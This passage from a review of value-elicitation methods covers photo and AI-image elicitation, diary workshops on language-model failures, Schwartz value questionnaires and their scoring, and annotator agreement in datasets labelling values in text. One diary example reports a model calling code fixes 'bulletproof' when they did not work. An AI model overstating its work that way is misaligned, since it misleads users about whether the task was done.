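Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche supported their argument with three studies that used pictures. In the first, homeless people photographed their own lives, so they decided what the conversation would be about. Staying connected to others and controlling one's identity emerged as important values. The second study used pictures to discuss RFID tags, small chips that a nearby reader can identify by radio. People can't see what the tags do, so a picture at least gave them something to react to. Participants' values included justice and being normal. The third study used a scrapbook of household products, and the discussions brought out the values of work ethic and togetherness.

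The last two studies fixed the subject before anyone spoke. A scrapbook of household products prompts people to talk about housework and family life, so it's not too surprising that work and togetherness came up. The homeless participants, however, could have photographed almost anything around them, so it's more telling that staying connected mattered so much.

We can compare these six values with the twelve on the 2003 list, using the definitions from 2006:

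| Value from the fieldwork | Closest value on the list | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Staying connected | Human welfare | Well-being needn't involve other people |
| Control over identity | Identity, or privacy | Identity means how people understand themselves; privacy covers only information about them |
| Justice | Freedom from bias | A system can be unjust without being biased |
| Being normal | None | |
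| Work ethic | None | |
| Togetherness | None | |

Three of the values are missing from the list, and the other three would be blurred, which could affect a design. Suppose a homeless man wants to decide how a future employer sees him. A designer who labels this as privacy might give him a password to protect his data, while one who understands that he wants control over his identity might give him a telephone number and postal address that don't reveal where he sleeps.

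Reading "human welfare" broadly enough to cover all six values would answer the criticism that the list is incomplete, but it would also make the list less useful, because a designer learns nothing from hearing that homeless people value their welfare.

The three studies give good evidence that fieldwork finds values that are not on the list, but weaker evidence that designers who started with the list would have missed them. To show that, a second team would have to take the list to the same people, and it might hear about staying connected as soon as it asked about welfare. The studies also can't show whether the photographs were necessary, because homeless people might have said the same things in an ordinary conversation with someone who was interested.

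### Pictures from an image generator

A city dweller who associates well-being with mountains can't easily photograph them. Partly for this reason, Figoli, Arzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Photo Elicitation Methods*, replaced photographs with images from Midjourney, an AI image generator. They tried the method with six doctoral students from their own professional network, in sessions of about 20 minutes.

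Each student first said what well-being meant to her and reduced her answer to three keywords. The researcher put these into a fixed prompt that asked for "a poetic scene of well-being" in an expressionist style, and the generator produced four images. The student described what she saw, related it to her memories and feelings, and chose three new keywords. After three rounds she looked at all twelve images and defined well-being again.

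The students' definitions of well-being changed a lot. At the start, five of the six described it as physical and mental. By the end, all six definitions were different. One student began with feeling "at home in my body and mind" and ended by describing a system of people, other living beings and the natural environment, which she said was not about her at all. Another moved from happiness, time and freedom from stress to openness, tranquillity and freedom to explore.

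Images helped in some of the conversations. One student kept returning to the idea of moving from one state to another. In a picture with fading, fragmented colours she saw something "slowly disintegrating", which gave her a more exact description of one moment in that change. She could also point to the part of the picture she meant, so the interviewer had less to guess. Images that seemed wrong were useful too, because students could say what was missing from them or what well-being was not.

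Figoli and colleagues conclude that the images helped people refine and articulate how they saw the value, but didn't fundamentally change it. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that students dropped some of their original ideas entirely. The researchers acknowledge that the process may have steered people away from their real views, and that without a control group they can't compare it with ordinary photo-elicitation.

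Two features of the design make it a serious possibility that the images steered the students' definitions. The researchers set the generator to produce unusual and highly varied images, and each student saw a different set. If people simply talk about what they see, their definitions will drift apart even if they started with the same view of well-being. The prompt also ruled out close-ups, which encouraged wide scenes that may well contain landscapes. The student who ended with the natural environment had not mentioned nature in her first definition or her first two sets of keywords.

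Answering the question again might also have changed the answers. Maio and Olson found that people's values shifted when they analysed their reasons for holding them, even without pictures. A fairer test would show each person two different sets of images on separate days. If her definitions were similar both times, they would probably reflect ideas she had before seeing the images.

### Starting from something that went wrong

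People may notice a value more easily when someone or something violates it. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger and colleagues used this idea to study researchers who rely on language models as assistants. For two weeks before a workshop, twelve participants kept a diary of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. They noted what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended, and could add screenshots. Like the homeless participants with their cameras, they collected the material themselves in their daily lives.

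At each of the four workshops, which lasted about three hours, participants shared two diary entries and asked what had happened, why it had mattered, and what value had been at stake. The organisers gave them a definition of values and some examples, but deliberately no list, and encouraged them to stay close to the situation instead of using words such as "fairness". This is more or less what Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche had asked for.

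The complaints in the diaries varied. One participant asked a model a broad question about movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked for fixes to code and received ones that the model called "bulletproof" but that didn't work. A third was planning research on mental health, and the model suggested that excluding people in crisis would conflict with an approach based on lived experience. The participant considered this suggestion ethically problematic. Ordinary feedback would have recorded all three complaints as negative ratings that differed only in strength, if at all.

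From cases like these, participants identified values such as scientific integrity, intellectual humility, confidence in one's own knowledge, nuance, human care and sustainability. Only sustainability clearly fits among Friedman and Kahn's twelve values. Some of the participants' values described how a model should behave, such as consistently and transparently. These were often means to values that described how people should behave, such as integrity and respect. Participants had in effect moved from means to ends, as people do in laddering interviews, but they started from an annoyance instead of a product.

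A diary of failures can only reveal values that a model has violated. If a model is always polite to someone, courtesy will never appear in her diary, however much she cares about it. Some participants also reported that the model had done what they wanted. The organisers had defined values as things that "matter in your work", which probably explains some of the emphasis on scientific virtues.

Arzberger and colleagues report that participants often struggled to connect what had gone wrong with values, and that many thought mainly about how the system should improve. Even professional researchers, with two weeks of notes and three hours of discussion, needed help to say what was at stake.

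Participants used pictures only later, when they chose from a prepared set of images to describe how they would like to deal with a model. One picked an image of goat herding, explaining that goats are less obedient than sheep and that a few rogue answers can make a whole system fail.

### From a conversation to a record

In all these studies, researchers turned what people said into a shorter list of values, and their choice of words affects the result. One student in the image study described a boy with people just out of his reach and wondered whether he was unsupported or unable to get to them. Figoli and colleagues coded this passage as "supported by others (connection)". The code is reasonable, but another researcher might have written "loneliness" or "asking for help", and a designer might respond differently to each.

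Figoli and colleagues also ranked each person's ideas by relevance. An idea ranked higher if the person mentioned it often, described it in detail, and linked it to other ideas. For the student who ended with the natural environment, connection and nature were core ideas, body and mind were moderately relevant, and being at peace with death was the least relevant. A computer could easily store this ranking, but the ranking measures how she talked, and someone may mention death only once because it matters so much to her that she doesn't want to discuss it. The researchers recommend the ranking only as a preliminary guide.

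Participants named the values in the workshops, and two of the researchers then separately grouped them into themes and compared their results. The researchers chose not to calculate how far they agreed, because they regard differing interpretations as part of what they are studying. Many qualitative researchers would accept this choice, but it leaves a developer unable to tell whether two other people would have found the same themes in the same diaries.

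Researchers also can't count these values across a population. Six doctoral students and twelve people from academic networks can show that a value exists, but not how common it is. A larger sample would help only partly, because each person ends up with her own categories. Before counting, researchers would have to decide whether "connection" in one interview and "supported by others" in the next are the same thing. They would have to merge people's phrases into shared codes, as Reynolds and Gutman did in their work on wine coolers, and would lose some of the detail that made the fieldwork worth doing.

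Photographs are also better at showing what people value than how much they value it. Pommeranz and colleagues tried photo-elicitation alongside a questionnaire and got richer descriptions of values from the photographs, but found it hard to learn how people traded one value against another. The workshops had a similar gap. One group said it had to balance reliability against sustainability, but its members were not asked how much of one they would give up for the other.

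A participant in another group suggested addressing this with a slider that users could move to negotiate between competing values while they work with a model. Each setting would be an annotation made by the person affected, in the situation where the choice arises. The workshops ended with sketches, so it is not yet known whether people could set such a slider consistently, or whether two people who chose the same setting would mean the same thing.

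## Value questionnaires compared with tags and interviews

Survey researchers have turned values into numbers for more than half a century. Their questionnaires take minutes and put everyone on the same scale, unlike the fieldwork with photographs. Pommeranz and colleagues gave one of these questionnaires to six people who also photographed their lives, tagged the pictures and talked about them, so we can compare what each method recorded about the same person.

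### Three questionnaires

The Rokeach Value Survey dates from 1967. Respondents get two lists of 18 abstract values, one of ways to behave and one of states worth reaching, and rank each list by importance. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) objects that the lists leave out tradition and power and are too abstract for people with little schooling. His text goes back to the planning of the European Social Survey two decades earlier.

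The Schwartz Value Survey mostly uses ratings. Respondents rate 57 values, each briefly explained, by how important they are as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Before rating each list, they choose its most and least important values as reference points for the rest.

Schwartz (2021) points out in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that a survey like this assumes people have put their values into abstract terms and can recall them. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) needs only the weaker assumption that they can recognise their values in someone else. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as a woman who looks for adventures and likes to take risks, and answer the question "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale. Nobody tells them that the subject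 is values. The question deliberately asks how much the adventurer resembles the respondent, which will probably keep her thinking about adventure. If it asked how much she resembles the adventurer, she might start thinking about everything else she knows about herself.

People can recognise a value more easily than they can come up with one. But someone who says that a portrait in a questionnaire is like her may just think that it sounds nice, which is also a problem with the master lists of objectives.

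### Working out one score

The European Social Survey has used a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire since 2002. Three items measure universalism and two measure each of the other nine values. The German research institute GESIS publishes the items and the scoring rules.

Suppose the nursing-home resident who wants to run her own life fills it in. One self-direction item describes a woman who likes new ideas and does things in her own original way, and the resident answers "somewhat like me". The other describes a woman who makes her own decisions and likes not to depend on others, and she answers "very much like me". With 6 points for "very much like me" and 1 for "not like me at all", these answers are worth 4 and 6. Her answers to all 21 items add up to 84, an average of 4. Her score for self-direction is the average for its two items minus the average for all of them:

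$$\frac{4 + 6}{2} - \frac{84}{21} = 5 - 4 = +1$$

Now suppose another resident gives the same two answers but says nearly every portrait is like her, so her total is 105 and her average is 5. Her score for self-direction is 0. Without subtracting each woman's average, the two would appear to value independence equally, although the second rates the other values just as highly on average.

People differ in how they use a scale, and subtracting each person's average rating removes much of that difference. Schwartz also gives a theoretical reason for the subtraction, which is that most actions serve some values at the expense of others, so behaviour should depend on how important a value is to someone compared with its rivals. But if the second resident does care more about everything than the first, the subtraction removes that difference too. It also prevents anyone from scoring high on every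 value, which brings the result closer to a ranking.

We can't tell from either woman's score whether she would accept a camera in her bedroom. Schwartz deliberately leaves situations out of his questionnaires because he wants to measure the priorities that people carry from one situation to the next. He notes that researchers can reword the instructions to ask about values in a particular setting, such as work or the family. That would get closer to a situated value, though "at work" still covers many situations.

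### Ranking against rating

The main argument for ranking values is that it makes people choose between them. Values are by definition things people approve of, so someone rating them can call them all very important. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a working paper on an American survey experiment, reports that ratings often bunch at the top of the scale for this reason. However, it also cites an estimate that ranking takes about three times as long as rating. Ranks are also awkward to analyse because each one depends on the others.

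In an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, some respondents sorted 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, good manners and obedience. They picked the three most desirable and the three least important, then the most desirable and least important of all. Others rated each quality from 1 to 5. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that both formats put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but the correlations between qualities differed. *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* traces much of this difference to people who rated everything about equally high. When the researchers removed these people from a sample of 466 adults, the ratings gave results much like those rankings usually give, which the researchers took as a sign that ranking may be the better method.

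That conclusion assumes that people who give equal ratings are avoiding a difficult choice. They may value the things equally, in which case ranking makes them report a difference that isn't there. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) tested which format better predicts people's attitudes and ethical judgements. The same participants ranked and rated 42 values, gave their attitudes to 30 controversial issues and judged whether 74 kinds of behaviour were ethically acceptable. Ratings did better overall across 36 expected links, such as the one between valuing honesty and disapproving of a dishonest act. Ratings also tended to predict better than rankings among the people who had distinguished least between values when rating, which is hard to explain if those people were only avoiding a difficult choice.

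The choice between rating and ranking may matter less than this dispute suggests. In *Two of a kind*, Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate or rank 17 aspects of a job twice, two months apart. Some used the same format both times and others switched. In both formats, the researchers found one group who cared most about the work itself and another who cared most about things like pay, security and hours. Of the people whose ratings put them in the first group, 71% were in the matching group when they ranked the items two months later, compared with 62% of those who rated the items again. For the second group, the figures were 71% and 80%. The comparison is rough because the ratings produced four groups and the rankings three, but switching formats seems to have added little to the change that occurred over two months anyway.

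The formats did disagree about good pay, which came out much higher in the rankings than in the ratings. Moors and colleagues speculate that people are reluctant to rate pay above other aspects of a job but feel free to put it in their top three. When the 13% who had first rated nearly everything alike later ranked the items, they fell into the groups in about the same proportions as everyone else. The data don't show whether they had ordinary preferences that the ratings concealed or picked more or less at random.

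### How far to trust a score

Using only two items per value lowers Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to items for the same value go together and has a maximum of 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. In the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, which covered 54,673 people in 29 countries, alpha ranged from 0.40 for tradition to 0.72 for achievement. GESIS explains that the items are meant to cover different parts of a value. One tradition item is about following customs and the other is about being humble and modest, and many people fit only one of these descriptions.

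People's answers to value questionnaires are fairly stable over time. Schwartz reports that students who took the Portrait Values Questionnaire twice gave similar scores, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.88 for students in Israel retested after two weeks, and between 0.62 and 0.82 for students in Germany retested after six weeks. But people who misunderstand a portrait in the same way each time can also give consistent answers.

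A stricter check is whether two questionnaires agree about the same person. When Israeli students took both the PVQ and the older Schwartz Value Survey, the correlation for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Yet the average importance of the ten values in the whole group was nearly the same on both, with a correlation of 0.95. Errors in individual answers largely cancel out in an average. So a questionnaire can describe a population well and still be a shaky guide to one resident. (Comparing populations has problems of its own. GESIS advises against comparing average scores between countries, because people with the same values may answer some items differently.)

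The ten values are also hard to measure separately. *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* (2009) reports difficulty separating them in early factor analyses, which test whether items measure distinct things. In the German data for 2012, the estimated correlation between power and achievement was 0.98, so the survey barely distinguished the two.

Questionnaire scores are linked to behaviour, but often weakly. Israeli students of economics or business scored higher on power than humanities students, at 3.54 against 2.66. In the 2012 survey, however, the correlation between benevolence and doing voluntary work was only 0.06, so benevolence scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in volunteering. Volunteering also depends on health, free time and being asked, and a score that leaves out such circumstances can't be expected to predict it well.

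Experiments that change what people have in mind might give better evidence that values affect behaviour. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues found in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* that people exposed to words about achievement did better at a puzzle and were less helpful to the experimenter, while words about benevolence had the opposite effects. This fits Schwartz's circle, where the two values conflict. But many priming experiments in psychology have failed to replicate, and even if these results hold up, they support the theory of values more than the accuracy of anyone's questionnaire score.

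### Six people and a week of photographs

Pommeranz and colleagues were working on software to help people negotiate job contracts, so they wanted to know what people value about work. Their participants were an IT consultant, a communications manager, a senior manager at a consulting firm, two part-time university employees with small children, and a man who had recently started his own business.

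Each participant spent a week photographing things they considered important in their lives, taking at least five photographs at work and at least five at home. They could also add older pictures. They uploaded the photographs to a website and tagged them. The researchers offered no list of tags and didn't define "value", to avoid influencing participants' ideas of what values are. Participants could leave private pictures out of the interview.

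Participants filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) the day before the interview, because its portraits might have influenced what they photographed if they had seen them earlier, and after the interview they might have answered with only the situations they had discussed in mind. In the interview, they explained why they had taken each picture, while the researcher interrupted as little as possible.

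The researchers then made three lists of values for each person. The first contained every value with an average PVQ answer of at least "somewhat like me". The second contained the values the researchers judged most important from the interview, based on how often the person mentioned something, in what context, and whether she smiled or frowned. The third contained the expressions from the person's tags that seemed to concern values.

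| Participant | Values above the PVQ cut-off | Some themes from the interview | Some of the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT consultant | 5 | fun, getting work done, freedom | responsibility, pride, frustration about commute |
| Communications manager | 6 | friends and family, learning, independence | friends, parties, self-sufficiency |
| Senior manager | 4 | results, recognition, relaxation | fun, results, proud |
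| First university employee | 3 | family, safety, colleagues | safety, love, job satisfaction |
| Second university employee | 2 | teamwork, efficiency, health | good teamwork, having facilities close by |
| Business owner | 7 | challenge, choosing his own projects | family, hobby, challenges |

To compare the lists, the researchers translated them into Schwartz's ten values. Fun and happiness became hedonism, while creativity, freedom and work-life balance became self-direction. After this step, most of the values from the PVQ also appeared in the tags and the interviews.

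This agreement is encouraging but hard to judge. The paper gives no figure for it and reports no check by a second coder, who could as easily have put work-life balance under benevolence if the person wanted time with her children. With ten broad categories and a week of remarks to sort into them, some matches would turn up even for two unrelated people. The tags and interviews also concerned the same photographs, so they weren't really separate measurements.

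### Where the methods disagreed

Universalism, which covers tolerance and concern for all people and for nature, passed the cut-off for four of the six participants, but it was almost absent from what they photographed and talked about. The closest example was the senior manager's remark about being tolerant towards his children.

The cut-off can explain this result without supposing that people claim to care about humanity but live for their friends and hobbies. In the item averages that GESIS gives for 2012, universalism averages about 4.8 out of 6, where 4 means "somewhat like me". By the rule that Pommeranz and colleagues used, the average respondent in that survey would hold all ten values except stimulation and power. Few people will say that a woman who wants everyone to have equal opportunities is nothing like them. This would fit well with Maio and Olson's idea that values are truisms,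 widely shared and seldom examined.

The photography task probably added to the gap. The instructions suggested a coffee break, a visit to one's grandmother or a romantic night out, which are all much easier to photograph than equal treatment of strangers. Someone may express universalism mainly by voting or giving to charity, and do neither in the week of the study.

The paper doesn't mention subtracting each person's average, which affects how we read the number of values in the table. Pommeranz and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire worked poorly for the university employee, who had only two values above the cut-off, and well for the business owner, who had seven. But the business owner may just have given higher answers to everything, like the second resident in the worked example. The subtraction wouldn't have removed universalism's high score, though. In the 2012 survey, universalism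 is still about half a point above the average for all items.

The other two disagreements concern the order of a person's values, which the subtraction doesn't change. The senior manager talked about results, recognition and being proud of his work and his family, and used several of these words as tags, but achievement wasn't among his important values on the PVQ. In an early version of the questionnaire, one portrait for achievement describes a man who likes to impress other people. A manager who cares about results may not want to see himself as that kind of man.

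The business owner showed the opposite mismatch. Power was his fourth-highest value on the PVQ, but it appeared in neither his tags nor his interview. He had turned down two contracts because they didn't fit his philosophy, and said he wasn't in business for the money. The researchers counted this as self-direction. They suggest that the questionnaire may reflect what he believes is important, and that the pictures may reflect what seems important in his daily life. It's also possible that he likes being in charge but didn't want to say so in a filmed interview.

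Four of the six participants found the PVQ difficult, although Schwartz writes that respondents report no difficulty with it. The communications manager said that the first sentence of a portrait often fitted her but what followed did not. For example, one item for power describes someone who wants respect from others and wants people to do what she says, and a respondent may want only the first. Schwartz's newest questionnaire uses a single sentence per portrait to avoid this problem. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) have also revised the European Social Survey's version, in *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes*, and it now has 20 shorter and simpler items.

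### What the tags recorded

Of the three methods, tagging is the most similar to annotation. The person tagging here was about as well informed as an annotator can be, because the values were her own and she had taken the picture herself.

Even so, tagging was hard. The senior manager and one of the university employees said they struggled to find a single word for a value, though both did after some thought. The other university employee and the business owner wrote full sentences instead. According to the paper, the business owner used no value words and only described his pictures, yet its table of results lists "free" and "challenges" for him. If the researchers were unsure whether "free" is a value word, software that collects such tags will have the same trouble on a larger scale.

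Only some of the tags that people did produce name values. "Self-sufficiency" is recognisably a value, but "happy" is a feeling, "parties" are events and "having facilities close by" is a convenience. "Frustration about commute" describes a problem without naming the value at stake.

An outsider may also learn very little from a tag, even when it clearly names a value. One participant tagged a picture of a laptop on a dinner table "calm", perhaps because it was calm to work at home, away from the office, or perhaps because the work was finished and the evening could begin. A designer might support home working in the first case and silence messages after six in the second. The participant presumably knew the reason, but the tag doesn't record it.

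Someone else could not have supplied the right tag just by looking at the picture. The senior manager had photographed a traffic jam from his car, and he explained that time alone there, with music and a view of the sky, was a welcome rest from a busy job. Most annotators would label the picture as stress, and the IT consultant, who complained about his own commute, might well have agreed with them.

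Counting tags doesn't show how important a value is to someone either. The communications manager used the tag "friends" five times, which may mean that friends matter most to her or that she saw a lot of them that week.

One of the university employees expressed her values more clearly in her tags than in her interview, although the tags left out some of what she talked about. The interviews gave the most detail about how a value worked in a particular situation, but several people who could describe what they liked about their jobs could not name a value behind it. When the communications manager said how important it was to her to have finally got a flat without roommates, she didn't use the word "freedom", although it was in her tags.

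### Trade-offs, and the lack of a standard

None of the methods revealed much about trade-offs. The PVQ can show that someone puts pleasure above security, but not how much security she would give up for a more enjoyable job. People tagged one picture at a time, so nothing prompted them to weigh one tag against another. In the interviews, only a few participants mentioned a trade-off unprompted. One of them, the IT consultant, had previously worked about 20 minutes from home and had accepted a worse journey for work he would really enjoy. This remark explains his tag about the commute, and it would be more useful than his five PVQ values to software that negotiates job contracts.

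The results from six people show that these methods can disagree about the same person, but the sample is too small to show how often this happens or which method works better for which kinds of people. A more serious problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that the study has no independent standard. When the PVQ shows power as a value and the interview doesn't, nothing else in the data can settle which is right.

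Some researchers treat the questionnaire as the standard. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Portrait* to check the value labels in two existing datasets. They asked people how similar the texts were to their own thoughts, then compared the answers with the same people's scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Only 5% of the sampled items in one dataset and 10% in the other matched their labels. This is a poor result for the labels, but each PVQ score rests on just two or three questions, so some of the mismatch must come from the questionnaire. Mismatches can also arise because a text can be about a value without appealing to the people who hold it.

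For the job-negotiation project, a fairer test would have been to offer participants pairs of realistic contracts some weeks later and see which method best predicted their choices. This would show which record is most useful for job negotiation. It would not reveal anyone's true values, because a choice between contracts also depends on rent and school hours.

### A tool for catching values as they arise

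Pommeranz and colleagues concluded that different people need different kinds of help to reflect on their values. They proposed a two-part tool. One part was a phone application with which a person would photograph a situation as it happened, tag it, note her emotions and judge whether the situation was good or bad, right or wrong, beneficial or harmful. She could add a brief reason. Her judgement was meant to reflect the gap between how things were and how she thought they ought to be.

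The phone might also suggest moments to record, such as after a long call or an exchange of messages with a favourite contact. The researchers had measured skin conductance during the interviews, and a first analysis suggested that it could identify at least 47.5% of the important situations. Because it could miss up to about half of them, the researchers warned against relying on it alone.

The second part was a website where the person could review her entries, do short exercises and decide what to share with the designers, who could then ask her about it. To design the exercises, the researchers interviewed counsellors, who help clients articulate their values professionally. The counsellors wanted small, concrete steps, such as choosing a picture or telling a story, before any talk of values. They advised against checklists and said that if someone contradicted herself, the system should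 politely ask her to say more instead of pointing out the contradiction.

This design keeps the one-word tag that people had found so difficult, but no longer relies on it alone. The tag "calm" would come with a photograph, an emotion, a judgement and perhaps a sentence explaining why the laptop was on the dinner table. A computer could sort the entries by tag or judgement, and a designer who didn't understand an entry could ask about it.

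When the paper appeared in 2011, a first version of the application ran on Android phones, but it lacked the feature that would suggest moments to record. The website existed only as paper sketches and prototypes with limited functions, and the researchers had not yet tested the finished design with users.

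## Labelling values in text: how far people and models agree

The people who tagged photographs for Pommeranz and colleagues knew what they had meant by each picture, but most datasets of labelled values rely on annotators who label other people's words. The annotators read an argument, a social media post or an interview transcript and decide which values it expresses. The writer or speaker usually isn't there to correct a wrong label, so researchers check whether several annotators give the same one.

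### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement flatters annotators when a value is rare. If hardly any texts concern humility, two people who never tick "humility" will agree nearly every time, even if they read nothing. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of inter-annotator agreement that corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is how often two labels for the same text differ. The expected disagreement, *D*ₑ, is how often they would differ if someone randomly shuffled all the labels across the texts. Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as shuffled labels would, and negative if they agree less often than that.

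Suppose two annotators read ten texts and decide whether each one expresses each of three values. They disagree about two texts every time, so their raw agreement is always 80%:

| | Common value | Less common value | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tick it | 4 texts | 1 text | 0 texts |
| Only one ticks it | 2 texts | 2 texts | 2 texts |
| Neither ticks it | 4 texts | 7 texts | 8 texts |
| Observed disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
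| Expected disagreement | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Alpha | 0.62 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

For the common value, the annotators produce ten ticks and ten blanks in total. Two labels drawn at random from these twenty differ with probability 2 × (10/20) × (10/19), or about 0.53, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53 = 0.62. For the rare value, only two of the twenty labels are ticks. Two labels drawn at random would seldom differ, so the same two disagreements push alpha below zero.

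Real datasets can be even more lopsided. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three annotators judged whether 698 values, rights and duties were relevant to the situations they were paired with. Pairs of annotators agreed 90% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, was only 0.07. Together, these figures imply that about 94% of all answers were the same, presumably "relevant". The annotators therefore had little chance to show that they could recognise an exception. A low kappa can come from careless annotators or from a lopsided set of items, so it helps to know the raw agreement as well.

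### Values behind arguments

Much of the work on labelling values uses short arguments. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues started this work with *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (2022), for which they collected 5,270 arguments, nearly all from the United States. Their list of 54 values extends Schwartz's with items from three other surveys.

Arguments often don't mention the values they depend on. For example, "Anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted" will mainly persuade readers who connect it with something like a safe country or proper behaviour. To bring out these connections, the annotation form used a version of the laddering question. Annotators imagined someone making the argument and judged whether that person, if asked "Why is that good?", might answer, for example, that it is good to have a safe country. They did this for all 54 values, taking an average of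 2 minutes 40 seconds per argument, or about three seconds per value. Laddering interviews take far longer, and the people interviewed explain their own reasons.

Three annotators labelled each argument. Their agreement, measured by alpha, averaged 0.49, which means they disagreed about half as often as they would have if their labels had been shuffled. If annotators tick a value in one argument out of twenty, an alpha of 0.49 means that when one annotator ticks it, a second does too only about half the time. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, and found that annotators sometimes confused values despite having descriptions of them. They also warn that their annotators, who all had a Western background, may have misread arguments from elsewhere.

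The researchers then merged the three sets of labels into a single "ground truth" using MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. They trained a language model, BERT, to reproduce the merged labels and scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels it finds). BERT averaged 0.25 on the 54 values and 0.34 on 20 broader categories, not much better than the 0.16 and 0.28 achieved by assigning every label to every argument. It did far better on some values than on others, reaching 0.81 for good health.

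Only 13 of the 27 annotators who had done most of the earlier work returned for a larger dataset in 2023. According to *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, the researchers inspected 727 arguments themselves, including those where MACE was split about evenly, and changed the labels where they thought it necessary. The "ground truth" for the most contested arguments is therefore partly the researchers' own reading.

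A public competition, ValueEval'23, used this dataset. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues report in *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) that 39 teams took part and that the winner combined twelve language models to reach an average F1 of 0.56 on the 20 categories. The best score for any category was 0.87, for protecting nature. Scores for stimulation, hedonism, humility and face (protecting one's public image) peaked at 0.39.

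The winning system did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, scoring 0.40 on arguments from an Islamic religious work and 0.27 on arguments from *The New York Times*. One likely reason is that about nine in ten arguments in the main dataset had more than one value category, compared with 41% of those from the newspaper. A system that learns to assign several values to every text will assign some that annotators didn't.

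More recent work uses single sentences. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, study roughly 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, taken from the 2024 competition and labelled for Schwartz's nineteen values. A sentence taken out of an article gives a reader less context than an argument with its conclusion attached. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) tests a method that first decides which broad group of values a sentence belongs to and then considers only the values in that group. It finds that enforcing this strictly can make the results worse.

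### The same post, read by several strangers

All of these datasets assume that each text has one correct set of labels. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue that social media posts often don't. They used a browser extension to collect 265,442 posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans. They selected 5,227 of these, using GPT-4o to screen out posts that were unsuitable or hard to understand and to find extra examples of rare values. A separate group of 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts, which took about an hour. The raters scored how strongly a post reflected each of the nineteen Schwartz values, from 0 to 6. The median post had six raters.

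To save time, raters first chose the broad groups of values they thought a post reflected, then considered only the specific values in those groups. Before starting, they had to complete training and pass a short test on posts with obvious values.

Even so, agreement was low. Epstein and colleagues measured it by rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the values in the same order for a post and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average between two people was 0.20. This measure can understate agreement, because if two raters each find a single but different value in a post, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that seventeen values are absent. It also leaves out cases where both raters found no values. The researchers therefore use these figures only to compare methods. The branching questions may have lowered agreement further, since a rater who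 rejects a broad group gives no score to any value inside it, so one early difference can lead to several.

Some of the disagreement was clearly about what the posts meant. One post reported a magnetic storm reaching the earth. A rater thought it expressed care for others, because it passed on useful information. Another saw humility and a love of nature in it, because the northern lights are a reminder of the earth's beauty. In another post, a football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater took it to be about gratitude and loyalty, and another took it to be about the player's success. The raters were paying attention to different things, and each reading makes sense given the reasons they wrote in the study's optional comments. Without those comments, the scores would just look inconsistent.

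People's own values also affected which values they saw in a post. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, dominance and both kinds of security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to find it. Chance alone would produce about one such result in nineteen tests. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. It's also possible that people who care about security are better at noticing it when it's there.

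The researchers then tested how well different sources could predict one person's ratings of a post:

| Source of the prediction | Average rank correlation with the person's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another rater | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts where raters largely agreed | 0.294 |
| The trained GPT-4o plus the person's answers to 25 questions | 0.334 |

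The 25 questions came from a pilot study in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts. Each question was about one post and one value, such as how far a post about getting out the nice plates for the holidays reflects pleasure. The researchers chose the pairs that best captured how people differed. Everyone in the main study answered the same questions. For each value, a statistical model then combined a person's answers with the trained GPT-4o's predictions.

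The final system agreed with people 66% better than other people did. Most of this gain, from 0.201 to 0.294, came from learning what raters have in common, and less than a third came from knowing the individual. Extra data may explain some of that smaller share, because the final models learned from ratings of 3,000 posts and the trained GPT-4o from only 600. The researchers tested the system on new posts but not on new people, so it may work less well for someone whose ratings it has never seen.

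Epstein and colleagues count personal security among the values that people agreed on most, because individual ratings were on average only 0.41 points from the consensus, compared with 1.62 for caring. But raters hardly ever saw personal security in a post, so most of them gave it a zero. Unlike alpha, average distance doesn't correct for the agreement this produces.

### Experts, models and two-hour interviews

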